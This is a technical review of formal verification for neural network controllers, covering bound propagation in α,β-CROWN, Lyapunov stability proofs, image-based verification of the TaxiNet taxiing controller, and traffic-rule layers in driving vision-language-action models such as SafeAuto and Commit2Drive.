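Most of this work uses α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain its two main steps, bound propagation and branch-and-bound, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Both steps can be illustrated on the three-neuron controller, where the task is to prove that $c(e)$ is positive for every offset from 0.5 to 2.5 metres.

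The simplest way to bound the correction is to bound each neuron separately. Over this range, half the first neuron's output is at least 0.25, the second neuron's output is at most 1.5 and the third's is at least 0, so the correction is at least $0.25-1.5+0=-1.25$. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it combines the first neuron's value at 0.5 metres with the second's at 2.5 metres, and the car can't be in both positions at once.

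Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input by replacing each neuron with straight lines in $e$. The first neuron is exactly $e$ here. The second is zero up to 1 metre and then rises to 1.5, so it never exceeds the line $0.75(e-0.5)$, which joins its values at the two ends. The third is never below zero. Hence

$$c(e)\ \ge\ 0.5e-0.75(e-0.5)\ =\ 0.375-0.25e,$$

which falls to −0.25 at 2.5 metres. That is much better than −1.25 but still inconclusive. The verifier can also tilt the lower line for the third neuron to $\alpha(e-1.5)$, with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 (hence the α in the name). The best choice, a quarter, raises the bound to exactly zero, which is still not positive.

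Branch-and-bound now cuts the range in half at 1.5 metres and starts again on each piece:

- From 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the third neuron is off and the second stays below $0.5(e-0.5)$. The bound is $0.5e-0.5(e-0.5)=0.25$.
- From 1.5 to 2.5 metres, all three neurons are on, so the network is exactly $0.5e-(e-1)+(e-1.5)=0.5e-0.5$. Its lowest value is 0.25, at 1.5 metres.

So each step corrects at least 25 centimetres from any offset in the range. The correction never overshoots, because the third neuron's output can't exceed the second's, so $c(e)$ is at most half of $e$. These two facts prove that $V$ decreases at infinitely many offsets, with three applications of the linear bound.

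The real task is harder because the function to bound contains the controller, the equations of motion and two copies of $V$, one for the current state and one for the next. Also, both the value of $V$ and its decrease approach zero near the target, so even a slightly loose bound fails there. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier to make cuts at the target. Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters it and stays there. If the bounds are still inconclusive at the time limit, the verifier returns "unknown", which leaves the controller's stability undecided.

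### How large the proofs are

One of the systems is a vehicle that follows a circular path of radius 10 metres at a constant 2 metres per second. The controller receives the vehicle's sideways offset and heading error and sets the steering 20 times a second. The controller has a few layers of eight neurons each, with fewer than 300 parameters, and $V$ is a network of similar depth with layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons. Yang and colleagues verified the controller in 39 seconds. The equations omit tyre slip, steering delay and changes of speed.

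Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, improved on this by training on the verifier's bounds instead of on single counterexamples. Their software splits difficult regions during training and hands the pieces to the verifier afterwards. They compared the results:

| System | Numbers in the state | Yang and colleagues: time, region | Shi and colleagues: time, region |
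|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle path tracking | 2 | 39 s, 18.27 | 3.0 s, 20.79 |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s, 6.26 | 5.3 s, 12.23 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.39 |
| Drone with laser range sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours, 0.0000000067 | 0.8 hours, 0.0000011 |

The region sizes are volumes in different units, so they are comparable only within a row. For the vehicle, the box has an area of 36 (offsets up to 3 metres and heading errors up to 3 radians either way). The newer proof covers 58% of it, or 39% with a tighter steering limit. For the drone with the sensor, the certified region fills only about 0.1% of the box. That figure makes the region seem smaller than it is, because in eight dimensions a box with 43% of the width in every direction would have the same volume.

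The 2025 method of Li and colleagues lets the box grow during training. For the vehicle, it certified a region five times as large as Yang and colleagues' in under four seconds. It treats time as continuous, which makes the bounds harder to compute, and the computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables. A pole balanced on a cart, which has four, took 21 hours. For the drone with six, 58 hours proved only that it never leaves a certain set, not that it reaches the target, and there is no proof for the drone with twelve.

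*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training control Lyapunov functions, and addresses it by using limits on how sharply a network can curve to obtain tighter bounds. But the largest full convergence proof described here still covers only eight variables, four for the drone and four for the errors in its estimate of them.

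### The verification competition and the distance to a driving model

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the July 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, about one-seventieth as many as Alpamayo 1.5. The gap is harder to close than this ratio suggests, as the table shows, because Alpamayo's input is 16 colour images of 320 by 576 pixels, or about 8.8 million numbers.

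| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov benchmark, simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Does $V$ decrease throughout part of the region? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label of one image survive changes of 1/255 per colour value? |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Does the label of one image survive changes to chosen pixels? |
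| Alpamayo 1.5 | about 10 billion | 8.8 million | Does the car stay stable and within its limits? |

Each verification problem for the large classifiers covers the neighbourhood of a single image, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change just one pixel. A stability proof has to cover a whole region of states and account for how each output affects the next input. The competition's Lyapunov benchmark requires that kind of proof, and its network has 275 parameters. Alpamayo poses a further difficulty because its language backbone is a transformer, whose operations are especially hard to bound. The networks in the transformer benchmark were deliberately kept to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of the test images correctly.

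The competition results also give a reason to check the verifiers themselves. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample (α,β-CROWN did so once). Mistakes can also occur before the verifier runs. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's code for an aircraft described by six numbers used a minimum where it needed a maximum, so the program checked a much smaller region than intended. After the group corrected the error, training no longer succeeded. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

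### Two separate obstacles

One obstacle to a stability proof for a driving VLA is the amount of computation it would take. Cutting each dimension into ten gives 100 pieces for a state of two numbers and 100 million for a state of eight. Shi and colleagues' verifier checked 2.7 billion pieces for the drone, whose state has eight numbers. Cutting up 8.8 million pixel values this way is infeasible. Verifiers for image networks instead split cases by whether individual neurons are on or off, but this also takes a lot of computation. Given 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on up to 14% of the problems for a set of seven-layer image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. Alpamayo would be harder to verify because it runs its networks many times per plan, once for each token and ten times for the path, and the bounds get looser with every run.

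Better algorithms may need much less time. Shi and colleagues' method cut the time for the sensor-equipped drone by a factor of eleven and made the region 164 times larger.

The other obstacle, the missing equation from the car's position to the camera image, would remain even if computing were free. The drone's laser sensor shows what such an equation looks like when it exists. For a drone at height $h$ above flat ground with tilt $\theta$, the distance along a ray at angle $\varphi$ is

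$$\frac{h}{\cos(\theta-\varphi)},$$

cut off at 5 metres. Yang and colleagues put this formula into the verifier along with the equations of motion. It assumes flat ground and no measurement noise. They leave images and point clouds to future work.

Allowing every pixel to vary within some range doesn't solve the problem. When a car moves 10 centimetres sideways, the pixels along the edge of a parked van may switch from dark to bright. A range wide enough to include both images also includes every mixture of them, most of which no camera could record. A proof would have to cover a huge number of these impossible images and would almost certainly fail. One competition benchmark describes camera movement properly, by computing images from a dense 3D scan of a room, but its movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car that travels at 4 metres per second and plans ten times a second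 moves 40 centimetres between plans.

Researchers can sometimes learn a missing equation from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball held at a set height, a system with three state variables, and obtains a certificate from dReal. For cameras, the closest equivalent is a network that generates images, as in work on the taxiing controller TaxiNet. In either case, the proof applies to the real system only as far as the learned model is accurate.

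### Proving only the final controller

A partial solution is to prove stability only for the small tracking controller, not for the VLA model. The path-tracking network above is such a controller, and verifying it takes seconds. A carmaker could verify its own tracking controller using more realistic vehicle equations, which would rule out one source of instability.

As with any tracking controller, the proof would not cover where the path leads or whether the model corrects a drift. The small controller also needs accurate inputs. In the path-tracking proof, it receives its exact offset and heading error. On the road, these values come from cameras and other sensors, and a half-metre error in the estimated position puts the car half a metre from where it should be, however stable the controller is.

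Finally, the proof applies to one fixed path, while a VLA model may supply a new one every tenth of a second. Suppose the controller halves the offset at each step, but each new path lies up to $d$ metres to the side of the last. The offset then satisfies $e_{\text{next}}\le e/2+d$, so a car that starts on its path never gets more than $2d$ away from the current one. If each shift is at most 10 centimetres, the car stays within 20 centimetres of the path, which is acceptable in most lanes. But if the path switches to the other side of a traffic island, it may jump by 3 metres, which is enough to put the car at the edge of the box covered by the path-tracking proof. The guarantee for the small controller therefore holds only if the difference between successive paths is limited. The VLA model doesn't provide such a limit, though software could enforce one.

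## TaxiNet: verifying a controller that steers from camera images

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, and several research groups have since used it as a test case for verification. The task is close to lane keeping. The network outputs the distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in degrees, and in the most studied version a one-line rule turns these into a steering angle:

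$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

If an aircraft is 2 metres off the line and pointing 5 degrees further away from it, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. If the estimates of offset and heading were exact, this controller would be even simpler than the path-tracking network, which a verifier can handle in seconds. But the estimates come from a camera image, so a proof has to cover the images too.

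### The set of possible images

The inputs a proof should cover are easy to write down for position and heading, for example everything from −10 to 10 metres and from −10 to 10 degrees, but not for images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that one would have to define every array of pixels that looks like a runway. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a developer who wants to prove that a network gives the right distance for every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically without an equation that gives the image for each traffic situation. Katz and colleagues add that allowing a little noise in every pixel doesn't solve this, because it leaves out coordinated changes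 such as skid marks or different lighting.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator, that produces runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two latent variables. The latent variables account for anything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which another network learns to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, while the generator learns to produce images that the other network misclassifies. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers accept only simple layer types.

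The images are only 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the version of TaxiNet that reads them is also small. The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that maps four numbers to a steering angle. The set of possible images can then be described by a range for each of the four numbers, which a verifier can handle.

The proof divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of 16,384 cells, each covering about 17 centimetres of sideways position and half a degree of heading. For each cell, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. Suppose these are −2.5 and −1 degrees. At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the heading changes each second by roughly the steering angle. After a second, the possible headings cover a range of about two degrees, which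 overlaps at least five cells. The verifier marks all of them as reachable and repeats the calculation from each.

Katz and colleagues checked two properties. The first is a constraint that the aircraft stay within 10 metres of the centre line. It holds from any position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small, and the proof is inconclusive mainly for aircraft near the edge that point outwards. The second is close to stability. If the aircraft starts anywhere within the runway limits and within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of states it can reach shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line and then stops changing.

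The result depends on the equations of motion, which assume a constant speed and no tyre slip, and on the generator, whose latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1. When the first verification results revealed odd artefacts in images near the ends of that range, the researchers cut it to ±0.8. This is reasonable if no camera would record such images, but it makes the set of images the proof covers partly a design choice.

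### How faithful the generator has to be

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what a generator must satisfy for such a proof to apply to the real system. Let $h(s,\omega)$ be the real camera image in state $s$ under conditions $\omega$, such as lighting and dirt, and let $g(s,z)$ be the generated image with latent variables $z$. The assumption is

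$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert h(s,\omega)-g(s,z)\rVert\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

In words, for every state and condition, some setting of the latent variables gives an image within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. If this holds and the verifier allows every generated image to change by up to $\varepsilon$, the proof covers the real camera.

Katz and colleagues had already measured something similar. For each training image, they computed the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce, where a distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. This is a good way to compare generators, and it showed that one left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. But it tests the assumption, which is about all images, on only 10,000 images from a simulator. Their proof also leaves no margin of $\varepsilon$ around the generated images, so even a known small error would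 require a new proof.

### A table of errors in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid generating images altogether. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. Because they only have to run the network, its size doesn't matter, and they could use a TaxiNet with 24 layers that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They divided positions into five zones and headings into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. For the heading, this gave:

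| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model randomly draws a heading estimate from the row for the true heading and a position estimate from the row for the true position. A simple controller picks a turn, and the aircraft moves to a new zone. The model is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps.

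The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight should not turn, but the errors in the two tables give it a 27% probability of turning right, which leaves it to the right of the line and pointing right. It then has a 3.7% probability of turning right again, which would take it past the 35-degree limit. This second turn almost always happens because the network estimates that the aircraft is on the centre line and misclassifies its heading as left. The probability of exceeding the limit this way within two steps is therefore $0.27\times0.037$, or about 1%. That would be far too high for a real aircraft, although the model is coarse, since a single turn moves the aircraft a whole zone. PRISM does the same calculation for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

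The output is a probability, which is a weaker kind of statement than the one Katz and colleagues proved. It also depends on the table, whose counts come from a finite sample. When Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to account for this, the software could handle only four steps in two hours. They also assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change over time.

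Another assumption is that errors at successive steps are independent, but glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The same problem affects a safeguard the researchers added, which rejects images likely to cause errors and takes new ones. It rejects 18% of images and raises the accuracy of the heading estimate from 70% to 76%. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row. This would happen about three times in 100 million if the images were independent, but ten images of the same glare are far from independent.

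*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these assumptions matter. It splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and makes a separate table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Over 40 steps, from a start that is at least 90% likely to be centred and straight, the worst-case probability of failure was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table for all images gave 30.7%, which overstates the bright-light figure tenfold and greatly understates the dark one. This happens because the single table in effect redraws the lighting at every step, while a real dark scene stays dark from one step to the next.

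The generator method avoids this particular problem because it lets the latent variables take any value at every step, including the same bad value every time. It therefore covers persistent glare if the generator can produce glare.

### Lane keeping and emergency braking

Ma and colleagues applied the generator method to lane keeping in the CARLA simulator and on a physical one-tenth-scale car. For CARLA, they trained the generator on 20,000 images from different towns and conditions, with the car up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre. For the small car, they had only 400 hand-labelled photos, which they used to adapt the CARLA generator. The images are still greyscale, 8 by 16 pixels.

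To save computation, they don't verify every starting state. They draw $N$ starting states at random and verify each one for all values of the latent variables. If the verifier succeeds for a fraction $\hat\alpha$ of them, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a random start is safe over the chosen number of steps is at least

$$\hat\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

They used 2,000 starts. Even if all of them passed, the formula would guarantee only a 97% pass rate at 95% confidence. A sharper formula for the case with no failures gives 99.85%, but a car that may leave its lane from one start in 700 is still not good enough. The bound also assumes that the generator is faithful, and Ma and colleagues don't report a value of $\varepsilon$ for any of their generators.

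Watson and colleagues also applied their error tables to a simulated small racing car that used a laser scanner instead of a camera. The worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right-hand bends in a row and 33.8% for four left-hand bends.

Emergency braking is the most developed driving example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and at first could not prove any of them safe, because the method rounds the car's position outwards to whole cells 60 centimetres wide. A car at 1 metre per second moves only 5 centimetres between images, but the computed range still reaches the next cell at every step, and eventually the obstacle. They reduced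 this error by treating up to three steps as one large network. On the taxiing task, this also shrank the final region around the centre line from 661 cells to 240.

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the remaining cells for grey images. They combined bound propagation with a search backwards from the collision. They also verified most of a colour version:

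| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could have prevented the crash. Under full braking, the modelled car decelerates at 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. The large number of unsafe cells therefore makes the controller look worse than it is.

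For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to produce what a sensor would record in each state. Their model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. This is a clear improvement in specification because readers can tell which conditions the proof covers and which it omits, such as rain, fog and a dirty lens.

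Akinwande and colleagues also compared generated images with simulated camera frames not used in training. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the grey GAN scored 0.449 and the colour world model 0.823. The one driving benchmark with no undecided cells therefore uses the least faithful generator they tested. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the sun's height for each frame while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their midpoint. The GAN's training images are also unpublished and may have looked different from the test frames. Both scores measure similarity to simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

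Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their world model produces exactly one image for each state. They also trained it so that the controller responds to a generated image as it does to the real one, because that response determines the car's motion. The bounds are tighter as a result, but the proof no longer covers changes in lighting. On a braking task with 96-by-96-pixel images, the car's path with generated images differed from its path with camera frames by an average of 4.45% of the state range. A proof that the car stops with a smaller margin than that gives little assurance about the original system. When braking strength also varied, the method left 56% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across the four tasks, the image part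 of the loop caused 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds.

These methods do not yet extend to the kind of network a VLA model uses. Akinwande and colleagues gave three distance-estimating networks ten GPU-hours each on the colour task. The verifier proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters and 55 for a slightly larger one with attention, the operation at the core of transformers. It proved 10 safe for an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, although this network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. Alpamayo 1.5 has almost 6,000 times as many parameters as that network.

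Faster verifiers would help with that, but not with the generator's fidelity. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats fidelity as a separate task, in which developers check after the proof whether the guarantee holds in the deployment environment. Geng and colleagues similarly suggest a statistical bound on how far the real and modelled paths diverge. Either approach would make the fidelity assumption measurable, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability and only for conditions like those sampled.

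### What text and other road users would add

A specification for a VLA model would need all of the above and more. For Alpamayo 1.5, a generator would have to produce 16 mutually consistent images, and the state would have to include the car's recent motion because the older frames depend on it.

Text needs a different kind of specification from images, because there is no useful range between "turn left" and "turn right" and nobody can check every possible sentence. The practical solution is to allow only a fixed list of instructions. Four manoeuvres and distances from 0 to 500 metres in steps of 10 give 204 instructions, and a developer could in principle attempt a proof for each. The specification would also have to define the correct behaviour when an instruction conflicts with the road, such as "turn left" where a sign forbids it. If passengers can type freely, software would have to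 convert their words into a listed instruction before the model receives it, or the proofs would not apply.

The model's own explanation is also text, but it doesn't need a separate input specification because the model computes it from the other inputs. The proof would still have to cover every explanation the model might write, since each can lead to a different path. Words in the scene, such as those on signs or lorries, reach the model through the cameras, so they belong in the image specification.

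Other road users enlarge the state and add variation to the images. The braking task has one obstacle that never moves, so two numbers describe the whole situation. Each nearby vehicle adds four numbers, two for position and one each for heading and speed. With three nearby vehicles and the ego vehicle, the state has 16 numbers, which gives $10^{16}$ cells if each number's range is split into ten pieces. Error tables have the same problem, because they need representative images for every cell. The specification must also limit how other road users can move, for example how hard they can brake, and the generator must be able to draw them in every colour, shape and pose the proof is meant to cover.

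The camera image is the same whether or not a child is hidden behind a parked van, but the safe action differs. Even a perfect image generator cannot distinguish these two states, so the specification must include assumptions about who might be hidden and how fast they might step out. If it allows for someone running out from behind every van, the car can be proved safe only at very low speed, but a proof that assumes nobody will run out does not cover accidents in which someone does.

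## SafeAuto: building traffic rules into a driving model

Nobody can yet verify a large driving model over every image it might receive, so some researchers try to make the model itself follow traffic rules. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines three changes: a training loss that makes numerical outputs more accurate, a weighted set of traffic rules that checks each proposed action, and a search for similar past drives. It applies them to Video-LLaVA, a general video-and-language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model receives a video clip and the car's recent motion, and answers in text with an action (such as slowing to a stop), a reason, and a speed and direction for the next frame.

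### Making written numbers more accurate

Like EMMA, SafeAuto writes numbers digit by digit. Ordinary training on text penalises all wrong digits equally. If the recorded speed is 12.46 metres per second, it penalises a prediction of 19.46 no more than one of 13.46, although 19.46 is much further off. For one scene with this recorded speed, 200 sampled predictions formed two separate peaks.

SafeAuto's loss replaces the single correct digit with a bell curve around it:

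$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i\,\Vert\,D(\mu_i,\sigma)\big).$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's probability distribution for digit $i$, $\mu_i$ is the correct digit, $D$ is the bell curve with width $\sigma$, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. When the correct digit is 2, the chosen width of 0.35 gives it a target probability of about 85% and gives 1 and 3 about 8% each. The weight $w_i$ shrinks by about 15% from one digit to the next, so errors in the leading digits count most. The predictions then form one peak around the true speed, and the root-mean-square speed error falls from 0.76 to 0.63 metres per second.

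The loss still compares digits instead of values, so it can mismeasure the gap between numbers on either side of a carry. For example, 09.99 and 10.00 differ by only 0.01 but differ in every digit. The loss also contains no traffic rules, so it trains the model to imitate the recorded drivers more closely even if they were speeding.

### From the driver's handbook to formulas

The rules come from the California Driver Handbook. The language model GPT-4o first rewrites each passage in a fixed form: when certain conditions hold, the driver should or should not do something, unless an exception applies. It then translates the result into a logical formula. The formula for a no-left-turn sign is $\text{NoLeftTurnSign}\Rightarrow\neg\text{TurnLeft}$, where the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not".

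The software applies its formulas to facts, some of which come from an object detector that detects traffic lights and signs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on a dataset with 23 minutes of driving footage from San Diego. GPT-4o also converts the car's recent motion and the model's proposed action into facts.

For BDD-X, one of the two test datasets, the final list has 35 formulas, but only ten of them express traffic rules. Sixteen support whatever action the model proposed, and nine concern the car's recent motion. None of the ten has an "unless", and none mentions another vehicle or a pedestrian. The red-light formula is

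$$\text{SolidRedLight}\Rightarrow\neg\text{Accelerate}\wedge\neg\text{LeftPass}\wedge\neg\text{Yield}.$$

The law requires drivers to stop at a red light, but this formula only bans accelerating, passing on the left and, oddly, yielding. A car that crosses the junction at constant speed therefore satisfies it.

### A red light, worked through

A Markov logic network combines the formulas. Each formula $f$ has a weight $w_f$, learned from recorded and simulated examples, and each possible action $X$ gets the probability

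$$P(X)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\,n_f(X)\Big),$$

where $n_f(X)$ is 1 if the action satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The action with the highest total weight wins. Formulas whose condition is false, such as the stop-sign rule where there is no stop sign, add the same amount to every action and cancel out.

The red-light formula has the highest weight in the BDD-X network. Suppose, for illustration, that it weighs 3, that each formula supporting the model's proposal weighs 2, and that each formula for continuing the recent motion weighs 1. The light is red, and the totals are:

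| Action | Car slowing; model proposes accelerating | Car speeding up; model proposes accelerating | Car speeding up; model proposes accelerating and passing on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow down | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep speed | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Accelerate and pass on the left | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

If the car is already slowing, stopping is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as accelerating. The software then adds a suggestion to stop to the prompt and queries the model again, as intended. If the car is speeding up, the most probable action is to keep its speed, which takes it through the red light without violating the formula.

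When the model proposes both accelerating and passing, two weaker formulas together outweigh the strongest one, the red-light formula, so the software accepts an action that this formula forbids. A single conflicting formula would have the same effect if its weight were large enough.

### Soft and hard constraints

The rule is a soft constraint, a penalty that other considerations can outweigh. Making it a hard constraint, which removes the forbidden options altogether, would mean giving it an infinite weight in the network or deleting every action that breaks it. No combination of proposals could then make the car accelerate at a detected red light.

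Soft rules are useful because the facts they rely on may be wrong. If the detector mistakes a lorry's tail light for a traffic light on a motorway, other evidence should be able to override it. But SafeAuto treats each fact as either true or false and ignores the detector's confidence, so other evidence can override an obvious red light as easily as a doubtful one.

Even if a rule in the network were hard, the car could still break it, because the network's conclusion goes back to the model as text and no component checks the new action and speed that the model then writes. Zhang and colleagues found that the network had almost no effect on the accuracy of the predicted speeds and directions, which would control the car.

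### What SafeAuto gained

The third part of SafeAuto searches the training data for similar drives. It condenses each drive's video, recent motion and detected facts into a single vector, and is trained to produce similar vectors for drives with similar written descriptions. On BDD-X, SafeAuto puts the two closest matches into the model's prompt as examples.

BDD-X has 16,390 training and 2,123 test conversations about driving videos. SafeAuto's errors on this dataset were 0.65 metres per second for speed and 3.85 degrees for direction, compared with 0.69 and 4.48 for RAGDriver, an earlier model that also retrieves past drives. The second dataset, DriveLM, has 3,447 training and 685 test conversations. SafeAuto chose the right behaviour in 74.6% of test cases, compared with 61.6% for the dataset's own model, DriveLM-Agent, and cut the average path error from 1.51 to 0.84 metres. Most of the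 reduction in path error comes from the choice of base model, because Video-LLaVA without any of SafeAuto's three changes already reached 0.86 metres.

Adding the parts one at a time shows what each contributed:

| Version | Correct action, BDD-X | Rule violations, BDD-X | Rule violations, DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| With new loss | 61.9% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| With retrieval as well | 91.0% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
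| With rule network as well | 92.2% | 4.5% | 0.75% |

Retrieval accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, but only when the search included the detected facts. Without them, accuracy stayed below 60%. The rule network removed about a quarter of the remaining violations on both datasets.

A violation rate of 4.5% would mean that the action breaks one of a short list of rules in about 96 of the 2,123 test cases. A lower rate would not rule out a violation in the next scene, and all of these tests are open-loop.

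### Rewarding a model for following the Highway Code

Two works from November 2026 move the rules into training. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, start with a 2-billion-parameter model that outputs throttle and steering. It first imitates an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, using about 20,000 images, and then learns by reinforcement from three checks drawn from the UK Highway Code:

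- The speed must not exceed the lowest of four limits, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- The gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least a base stopping distance multiplied by a factor for the conditions.
- The car must begin to slow when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority in one of several listed situations, such as at a zebra crossing.

For each image, the software samples four candidate actions and uses a bicycle model to predict where each would take the car. A separate vision-language model supplies the facts about the scene. If $n$ checks apply, the reward for action $a$ is

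$$R=\frac1n\sum_r s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2,$$

where $s_r$ is 1 for a satisfied check and −1 for a violated one, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of satisfied checks, and $a^*$ is the action of the driver being imitated.

The last term can outweigh a rule, much as in SafeAuto. Suppose all three checks apply and the recorded driver used full throttle where one of them requires none. Releasing the throttle satisfies every check and earns 1.05, but departing from the recording subtracts 1, leaving 0.05. Copying the driver breaks one check but earns about 0.37, so the reward favours breaking the rule.

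Such cases can't have been common, because the training worked well overall. On about 3,600 test images, the best of three training algorithms raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6%. The change was largest for priority, where the imitation-trained model slowed in none of the applicable images and the final model slowed in all of them. The score for following distance improved only a little, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

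The perfect score for priority seems fragile. When Dagda and colleagues removed the speed check from the reward but kept the priority check, priority violations rose to 5.4%, close to the 6.1% seen without the priority check. The reward also has no term for completing the journey, and the best variant braked more often than the other two. All the evaluation is offline, and the finished model drives without the checks.

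### Commit2Drive: a binding decision and a trained response

*Commit2Drive* comes closer to enforcement. Its language model chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and a target value, such as the distance within which to stop. A second part of the model turns the decision into a trajectory.

The first step contains a hard constraint. When the model classifies the light for the car's lane as red, the software removes "keep speed" and "accelerate" from the list before the model chooses. The model can't override this rule, but "slow" always remains on the list, so the car could still cross the junction at a reduced speed.

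The second step, from decision to trajectory, is a soft constraint. Ordinary driving data has one trajectory per scene, so a planner can copy it and ignore the decision. The developers therefore gave the planner a different trajectory for each permitted decision in the same scene. For example, one trajectory brakes to a halt along the recorded path and another keeps its speed. On ten simulated routes, the planned trajectory then contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive, the earlier model that the developers built on. *Commit2Drive* describes this consistency as learned and not guaranteed, since no component corrects or rejects a trajectory that departs from the decision.

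The car's actual motion over the next few seconds still didn't match the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model replans at every step and its next decision may be different. Commit2Drive completed 55.9% of the full set of 220 Bench2Drive routes, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive on the same hardware.

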